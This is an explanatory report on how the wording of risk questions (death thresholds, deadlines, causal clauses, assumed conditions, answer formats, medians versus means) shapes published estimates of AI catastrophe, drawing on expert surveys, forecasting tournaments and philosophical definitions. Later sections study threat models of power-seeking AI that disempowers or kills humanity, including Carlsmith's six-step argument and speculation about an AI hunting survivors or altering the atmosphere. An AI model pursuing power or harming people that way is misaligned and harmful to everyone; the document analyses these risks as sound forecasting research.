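# How definitions of AI catastrophe and rules of causal attribution change estimates of AI risk

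## What a risk question asks and who answers it

An estimate of AI risk is the probability a person gives when asked how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers call it an elicited probability because it comes from judgement rather than a calculation from data or a model. People in and around the AI industry call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and mostly leave doom undefined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual meanings as human extinction, the collapse of civilization, or permanent disempowerment (a lasting loss of humanity's control over its own future), and finds no standard method for estimating the probability. Individual estimates range from nearly zero to 99.99%, the figure Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

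Specialists had discussed these figures for years before a resignation brought them to a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human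 extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wondered which outcomes those might be.

Much of the coverage compared the percentages at face value. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put Hubinger's figure next to the 10% to 20% chance of extinction given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Fortune (2026) reported the same range from Hinton as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", in the words of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase specifies no death toll or date, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presented it as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay against such estimates, changed Hubinger's deadline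 from ten years away to 2030.

Nolan pointed out that Hubinger's 10% was close to a 10% from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Two other reports also gave figures of about 10%, but the four figures have little else in common. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and found 18 of them above 10% for "catastrophic" harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported another 10% from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts who answer new questions every few months.

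| Whose figure | What must happen | By when | Assumed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Nolan: one person, above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| AI researchers in 2022, in Nolan: typical answer 10% | Loss of control over advanced AI leads to extinction or something similarly severe | No deadline | None stated |
| Saeri and colleagues: panel average above 10% for each of 18 risks | More than 1 million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | Late 2030 | Business as usual |
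| LEAP, in Forecasting Research Institute: middle expert, 10% | An AI-related catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

A reader who averaged these rows would get a 10% chance of nothing in particular.

Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison explains the alarm, but aviation risk estimates come from a century of accident records. Estimates for AI would need a similar reference class, meaning a set of past events from which one could count a frequency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the proposed classes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't resemble an AI catastrophe. Hinton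 calls anybody's number here a "wild guess". Because there is no frequency to check an answer against, only the wording of the question determines what the number refers to.

### The six parts

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls a remedy for vague forecasts from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied how badly experts predict. Tetlock's remedy is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Waiting is of little use when the forecast is about human extinction, but the measure and the deadline still help. A risk question needs six parts: the outcome, the death threshold (the number or share of people who must die), the time window, the causal clause that ties the outcome to AI, the conditions that the respondent should assume, and the format of the answer.

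LEAP's question of May and June 2026 has all six parts. The outcome is mass death, and the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The windows close in 2030, 2050 and 2100. The causal clause requires that AI directly cause the catastrophe. The panel answered under several assumptions about the speed of AI progress, and the answer is a probability.

If a risk question is about a lasting loss of human control instead of mass death, the outcome can occur without anyone dying. Someone who expects AI systems to take over the running of the world but leave people alive should therefore give a low estimate for mass death and a high one for loss of control.

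The death threshold matters at least as much. Experts on the panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date. These two questions differ in more than the number of deaths, because the first also counts financial damage. Saeri and colleagues put lives, money and institutions on a single severity scale because they had no better one. They acknowledge that harms at the same level may not be equally severe, and that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

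The panel's experts gave a different probability for each time window when they assumed nothing about the speed of progress. They gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A steady risk of about 0.07% a year would produce roughly 0.3%, 1.7% and 5% over the same periods, so all three estimates could reflect one unchanging belief about annual risk. Shendruk's essay changed the window for Hubinger's 10% estimate from ten years to the end of 2030. If the risk is spread evenly, that change raises it from about 1% a year to about 2.4% a year.

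Without the causal clause, the panel's figures rise to 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, for a catastrophe of any origin. Rewording the clause can also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts these questions to AI models, and in that version it requires AI to be the "proximate cause", the nearest link in the causal chain. Readers might disagree about whether a war that begins with an AI system's error and ends with nuclear weapons meets that requirement.

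When a question assumes a condition, the event stays the same, but the respondent gives a conditional forecast, which is the probability of the event if that condition holds. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10% under business as usual, but only five when they assumed "pragmatic mitigations". Those two sets of estimates differ because the assumed conditions differ, not because the experts changed their minds.

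The answer format can affect the recorded estimates without changing the event or the assumptions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave an audience at Harvard seven options, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who thinks the risk is 3% would choose the same option as someone who thinks it is one in a million.

The Harvard survey also shows how hard it is to compare estimates when several parts of a question or survey change at once. Kestin and Soares adapted a question that AI researchers had answered in 2023, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' typical answer was 5%, while the Harvard audience's was about 50%, before the talk began. But the new version told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered boxes instead of asking for a typed number. There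 had also been more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, and the Harvard respondents had chosen to attend a lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences, but how much each contributed to the tenfold gap can't be determined from the two results.

### A different event, or only a different answer

A person can consistently give two different estimates if rewording the question changes the event it describes. For example, someone can believe there is a 62% chance of a disaster that kills 50 people and a 2% chance of one that kills 800 million, and both estimates may be correct. In a framing effect, the new wording changes the answer even though the event is the same, so at most one of the two estimates can be right.

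The largest framing effect on record in this field comes from members of the public. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several hundred people whom his team recruited online put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2%. The team then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The typical answer fell to one in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000. The experiment shows that many people have no settled number in mind to report. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, since a list of tiny probabilities may itself pull answers down. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she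 had to be an optimist about AI and offered something like 15%. That figure is understandable as a way of saying "not too worried", but it is enormous as an input to a cost-benefit calculation.

One rule of probability helps to tell the two effects apart. If every way for event A to happen is also a way for event B to happen, then A lies inside B, and A cannot be more likely than B:

P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A is included in B.

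So extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and a catastrophe caused by AI cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. If every member of a group gives estimates that follow this rule, the group's median and average estimates follow it too. The rule does not determine how far apart the two probabilities are. The narrower event could be nearly as likely as the broader one, or a million times less likely.

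An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it, and researchers can use this rule to check survey answers. In the 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified that humans lose control of the AI. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the narrower event received the higher probability. No definition can justify that, although different respondents saw the two versions of the question.

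The rule can also show that a disagreement is real. Hubinger's event, AI killing everyone within a decade, is part of the researchers' broader one, which includes disempowerment and has no deadline. Anyone who gives the first more than 10%, as Hubinger does, must also give the second more than 10%, but the typical researcher gave it 5%. Different definitions of doom can't explain that gap, so Hubinger and the typical researcher disagree about AI itself. The rule can't be used to compare Hubinger's estimate with the 10% from Saeri and colleagues, because neither event contains the other. An extinction in 2034 would fall within Hubinger's time window but outside theirs, and a cyberattack costing $100 billion in 2029 would count only under their definition.

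### Who answers, and by what means

In these studies, AI researchers are people who build machine learning systems or publish on machine learning. They know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* traces some of them to a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. AI safety specialists study how advanced AI could go wrong, and often entered the field because they were already worried about the danger. The public is usually a paid online sample, sometimes weighted to match the population.

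The groups that answer risk questions have different backgrounds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. The groups also differ in how well they have predicted AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI development and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public. No one can yet have a similar track record on AI catastrophe. The ranking of the groups' estimates can also change with the event. Superforecasters tend to give much lower probabilities than experts for extinction, but for LEAP's event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public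 35%.

Ways of collecting risk estimates differ in how much work they require of respondents. A survey collects answers once, often in a few minutes. In a tournament, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters write out their reasons, argue with one another and compete for prizes. An expert panel such as LEAP questions the same people in waves, so researchers can track how their views change. A prediction platform is a website where anyone can forecast, and rules written in advance, called resolution criteria, determine whether the event has happened. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts from four leading AI models. At launch, their middle estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times that of LEAP's experts on a similar question.

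### Median and mean

All these instruments reduce many answers to one published figure. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. If the most worried person answers 20% instead of 80%, the mean falls to 7.6% and the median stays at 5%.

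The mean of a set of risk estimates can be well above the median because a probability cannot go below zero. When most answers are near zero, the unusual ones can only be far above them, and they raise the mean. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a headline could use either figure to describe the same answers. The opposite happened after the Harvard talk, where the audience's median was about 70% and a few unusually low answers brought the mean down to 56.9%. The median better describes a typical respondent, while the mean reflects the weight of a worried minority, which is sometimes what a reader wants to know about. Reports therefore need to state which one they use. The 10% from LEAP is a median and the figures above 10% from Saeri and colleagues are means, so those two rows of the table would not be strictly comparable even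 if both panels had answered the same question.

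## How the number of deaths required changes the answer

Each question with a death threshold asks for one point on a curve. For every number of deaths x, the curve gives the probability that at least one event kills x people or more before the time window closes:

S(x) = P(at least one event kills x or more people)

An event that kills ten million people also kills at least one million, so the probability of an event that kills at least x people cannot increase as x rises.

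How steeply the curve falls is a belief in its own right. Take a threshold x and a larger one, y. Any event that reaches y has passed x on the way, so the ratio of the two heights is a conditional probability:

S(y) / S(x) = P(some event reaches y, given that some event reaches x)

Someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people, and a 9% chance of extinction, believes nine in ten such disasters would kill everyone. That makes sense if the danger is a hostile system that people can't stop. Someone who gives the same 10% to a million deaths but only 0.001% to extinction thinks one such disaster in 10,000 would kill everyone, and so sees AI disasters as similar to wars or industrial accidents. These two people would appear to agree in a survey that covered only the million-death threshold.

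In the play-money prediction market *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders divide 100% among bands of harm that an AI system might cause within three days by 2027. The rules treat a thousand deaths and a billion dollars of damage as equal. At one point the prices implied a 5% chance of at least 100,000 deaths or the equivalent in money, 10% for at least 10,000, 15% for at least 1,000 and 35% for at least 100. Too few people had traded for the prices to be a guide to the real risk, but they show how much the highest band can affect the expected toll. The market's expected toll was 142,000 deaths, and the 5% in the highest band accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

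### The same forecasters at two thresholds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence of how quickly people think the probability of a catastrophe falls as the number of deaths required rises. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

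The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict one another's forecasts and score higher for closer predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

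The participants answered two questions about AI that differ mainly in the number of deaths required. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. Extinction meant the end of the species or a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
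|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | About 18% |

The ratios make sense only if every extinction also counts as a catastrophe. Under the five-year rule, even a slow extinction would count if it happened by 2100. There are fewer than 16 five-year periods between 2022 and 2100, and if at most a tenth of the people alive died in each, more than 18% of humanity would remain in 2100.

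The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. At the lower threshold of 800 million deaths, the experts' figure is 5.6 times as high. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the implied chance that a catastrophe of that size would cause extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill 800 million people, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would cause extinction.

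These ratios are only a rough guide to what individuals believed, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 4%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.9%, a ratio of 9%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 1% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The tournament's medians also depended heavily on whose answers were included. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median for extinction was 0.225% instead of 0.38%. Among the fifth of experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median for catastrophe was 3% instead of 12%, as large a change as raising the threshold from a tenth of humanity to everyone.

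The time window also affects how steeply the estimates fall as the number of deaths required rises. For 2030, the superforecasters gave 0.01% to catastrophe and 0.0001% to extinction, making extinction 1% as likely as catastrophe. They seem to have thought that the AI systems of the 2020s might conceivably kill a tenth of humanity but would almost never kill everyone, while later systems might.

The teams explained in writing why they gave human extinction a lower probability than 800 million deaths. Many forecasters thought the last survivors would be extremely hard to reach. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation, number about ten thousand, twice as many survivors as the definition of extinction allows. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI system at war with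 humanity would have no reason to hunt down. Some forecasters added that several well-armed states would fight back.

Participants with higher estimates replied that an advanced system could invent new ways of killing, or could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect without hunting anyone. For example, it might take oxygen out of the air to stop metal from corroding. Living in a remote village, which offers some protection from an army, would not protect people from a change in the atmosphere. Estimates therefore depend heavily on whether people expect an AI system to kill deliberately or to destroy what humans need to live.

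The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons fell much more steeply as the number of deaths required rose. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but thought nuclear weapons roughly a tenth as likely as AI to cause extinction. By these estimates, about one in a hundred nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction, compared with nearly one in five AI catastrophes. Raising the threshold from the deaths of a tenth of humanity to extinction therefore makes AI, rather than nuclear weapons, the greater danger in their forecasts.

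The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. Those outcomes can't show whether 18% or 25% is closer to the truth, since no AI catastrophe of the required size has occurred.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The LEAP panel's question has a low threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming that it does. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% probability of an event by 2050 gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces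 into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

The same experts gave a 2% probability to the death of a tenth of humanity. That toll is 16 million times larger than 50 deaths, but its probability is only 31 times lower. On average, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by a little over a third. In the tournament, the single tenfold step from 800 million deaths to everyone cut the experts' probability by three-quarters. The comparison is loose because the two panels answered in different years and about different periods, and the LEAP question also counts money. But it suggests that the probability falls gradually across small and medium-sized disasters and then sharply as the toll approaches everyone, as we would expect if people think AI could do enormous harm but the last survivors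 would be hard to kill.

Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than the experts at 50 deaths, but lower ones at both of the tournament's thresholds. Their reputation for scepticism about AI risk therefore fits only some of their estimates. They expect AI to be involved in a disaster the size of a plane crash, but doubt that such disasters grow to kill millions.

The money clause in the LEAP question makes the event broader. For any two outcomes A and B,

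P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The probability of the combined event is at least that of the more likely outcome and at most the sum of the two probabilities. Readers can't tell from a published figure of 62% how much of it comes from deaths. The death clause probably accounts for most of it, because a single plane crash can kill 50 people, while few single events of any kind cost $100 billion.

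### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team is mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland, also combined deaths with money, but in very different proportions. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the opacity of AI systems.

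For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

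Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophic harm above 10%. The highest were AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%), and concentration of power at 18.0%. False information was at only 12.8%, but it was among the five worst risks by average severity, which takes all five severity levels into account. Environmental harm was not among those five, although PPC Land (2026) reports a higher chance of catastrophe for it, 17%. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between AI developers. It did not fall below 5% for any of the 24 risks.

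Adding these percentages would not give the total risk from AI, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the categories covered the same few disasters, the total could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

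Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their panel consists of specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Panelists rated only their own field, which may have raised the figures further. They treat 10% as a convenient reference level and note that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below it.

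Those definitions cover ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, infrastructure, civil rights and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the ratings, reports that experts were told to use the highest severity level where several types of harm are possible, so catastrophic harm in one area is enough. A global collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, and so does a "total surveillance state". Even the definition for physical harm doesn't require deaths, since it reads "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity", and a threat can exist without anyone dying.

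The University of Queensland (2026) announced the result as at least a 10% chance of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That follows the study's definition, but a reader who remembers only the deaths will misremember the result, because the experts never estimated the chance of a million deaths separately. For dangerous capabilities, their answers are consistent with any chance of a million deaths from zero to 21.5%.

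One member of the panel objected to the money thresholds. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage is $10 million, which counts as "substantial". If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each lose a year's work, the damage is $100 billion, the threshold for "catastrophic". The panellist pointed out that this could happen while society as a whole flourishes. The objection is strong for the category of inequality and unemployment, because the scale counts the engineers' lost wages but doesn't subtract what everyone else gains from cheaper software. An expert could therefore put a high probability on catastrophe while expecting AI to make the world richer. The objection is weaker for a risk such as engineered weapons, where there is little gain to subtract.

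### What a death is worth in each question

Every question that joins deaths and money with an "or" implies an exchange rate between them. This rate helps show which threshold is easier to meet, though nobody means it as the value of a life. In the prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, each death explicitly counts as $10 million. For the other questions, the rate is the money threshold divided by the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with a question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which implies a rate of $200 million per death.

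| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, in Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

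LEAP's rate is 20,000 times that of the Delphi study. Almost any disaster that kills a million people would also cost more than $100 billion, so the Delphi study's death clause adds very little that its money clause doesn't already cover. The answers might therefore change a great deal if the money clause were removed, but hardly at all if the death clause were.

For the same reason, similar results can mislead. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel's judgements were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, but the Metaculus question requires a thousand times fewer deaths and twice as much damage than their definition does. This agreement is at best evidence that both groups expect expensive AI disasters, and it doesn't show what either group thinks about deadly ones. The tournament counted only deaths, with a threshold of 800 million, and its forecasts for 2030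 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues describe their own definition as "more lenient".

A forecast from 2024 comes closer to isolating the threshold of a million deaths. Members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They put AI at 10%, below war at 23% and natural pandemics at 22%. Six people answered the AI question, with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group's 10% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high answers than a plain average. The plain average is 17%.

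If AI as a whole has a 10% chance of killing a million people in a single year at some point in a decade, it would be odd for 18 separate kinds of AI risk each to have more than a 10% chance of doing so within five years. The Delphi study's broader definition is a plausible reason for the gap, but its panel may also have been more worried, and its figures are plain averages.

One Samotsvety forecaster showed the calculation behind a high estimate. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. The forecaster counted deaths in wars fought with AI as deaths due to AI, but another forecaster wasn't sure whether such wars belonged under AI. The categories were designed to overlap, so a biological weapon invented by AI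 and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

### Shares of humanity, and tolls over time

The tournament and LEAP set their thresholds as a share of humanity, while the Delphi study and Samotsvety used a fixed number of deaths. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people today, and would be a billion if the population grew to ten billion. A fixed threshold, such as a million deaths, becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows.

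The difference matters most when forecasters use history. A million deaths in 1400 was a far greater share of humanity than it is now, so counting only past disasters that killed more than a million would leave out smaller ones that killed as large a share of the people then alive. One of the forecasters at Samotsvety therefore used death rates from 1400 to 2000 and got a 21.5% chance of an equally deadly war within ten years. The group tried both methods for pandemics. Four pandemics killed more than a million people in the last hundred years, which gives about a 33.5% chance per decade. When the threshold is converted to 0.0118% of the population, deaths were above it in 12 years of the same century but rose above it only four times. Three of those 12 years might belong to a single pandemic, so a forecaster who counted each year as a new pandemic would overstate their frequency threefold.

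A death threshold also needs a time period. The group's forecasters noted that the collapse of the Soviet Union led to an estimated three million excess deaths in Russia over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 300,000 a year, well below a threshold of a million in any one year, although the total is three times as high. A gradual AI disaster that shortened millions of lives might never count for the same reason. The Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days, would also fall short of the threshold.

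Adding up losses over several years has the opposite effect when the threshold is in money. Saeri and colleagues first set their catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is now above the "severe" range but below the "catastrophic" one. The change also didn't settle whether experts should add up losses over the five years. If they should, a steady loss of $20 billion a year reaches the new threshold, even if no single event would ordinarily be called a catastrophe.

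Ordinary losses from cybercrime accumulate quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts expect losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. If losses rise steadily between those dates, they will total more than $150 billion for 2026 to 2030. Only some of that damage would be due to AI, but an expert who adds the years together could reasonably expect cybercrime alone to come near the threshold.

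A rule that counts only single events excludes all such losses, along with some that many people would want to count. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* applies this rule by requiring a single incident with $1 billion of damage, which equals 100 deaths at its rate for converting deaths to dollars. If AI-driven cars killed a thousand people in a thousand separate crashes, the answer would still be no, even though the toll would be ten times the threshold.

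## Extinction, collapse and loss of human control

A death threshold, however low, does not cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Some risk questions are therefore about existential catastrophe instead of deaths, and others combine extinction and disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes outcomes that these questions often merge. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization. Under permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and rich, but they have no meaningful influence over civilization's direction and no realistic way to regain it.

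A very high death toll doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes, since a war that killed billions might leave survivors who eventually rebuild.

### Extinction and lost potential

Even extinction has more than one definition. In the 2022 tournament, a human population below 5,000 counted as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a population extinct only when its last member dies, even if it was already too small to reproduce.

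In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines whether existential catastrophe could be defined as extinction. She revises the definition from the end of the human species to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She specifies "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, since the universe will one day be unable to support life. She refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than the human species because our descendants could evolve into another species, or give way to other beings with equally rich lives, without anything terrible happening.

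This still leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war could reduce humanity to subsistence farming forever, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to rule the world permanently. Not everyone agrees, either, that extinction would be enormously bad. If the goodness of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, extinction destroys a vast amount of it. The loss is less obvious to people who think that ethics concerns only how actions affect particular people, since people who are never born don't exist to be harmed.

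Most writers instead define existential catastrophe by what humanity loses. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in 2020 to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, and her main difficulty with both is the word "potential".

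Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover destroys none of it, because the regime might yet fall. Greaves finds this unacceptable and turns to expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified form, an event C is then an existential catastrophe if

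E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would be reasonable for α, and so would 50%.

Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, life under the dictatorship 1 and a free future 100, and that the expected value before the takeover is 60. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2. The takeover has removed 97% of the expected value, so it counts as a catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. An event that removed 70% would count only if α were 50%.

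The choice of definition can change a forecast even when forecasters agree about the future. Suppose they all see a 10% chance of this dictatorship, expect one such regime in a hundred to fall, and see no other danger. They should answer 0% if a catastrophe must eliminate the best possible future, 9.9% if it must actually destroy most of the future's value, and 10% if a collapse in expected value is enough.

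Greaves prefers to read "if C" causally, so that when citizens discover that their dictatorship is permanent, their discovery does not count as causing the catastrophe. She also considers requiring the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom does, because otherwise a brief episode of suffering on an astronomical scale could count as a catastrophe even if life then returned to normal.

### Losing control suddenly or gradually

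In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, separates the loss of control from the question of whether it would be a catastrophe. He breaks one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The last column below shows these probabilities multiplied together.

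| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power, causing damage on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
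| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first five steps are predictions about events, but the sixth is mostly a value judgement. He leaves a 5% chance that the AI systems would create a good future by themselves. A reader who accepted his first five numbers but thought a good future as likely as a bad one would get 2.7% instead of 5.1%, without expecting AI to do anything different. The 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes the predictions. It argues that showing power to be useful to an AI system isn't enough, because the system must also care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment.

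Carlsmith counts only disempowerment that nobody intended. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, if people choose to do so with full understanding. His estimate also leaves out scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

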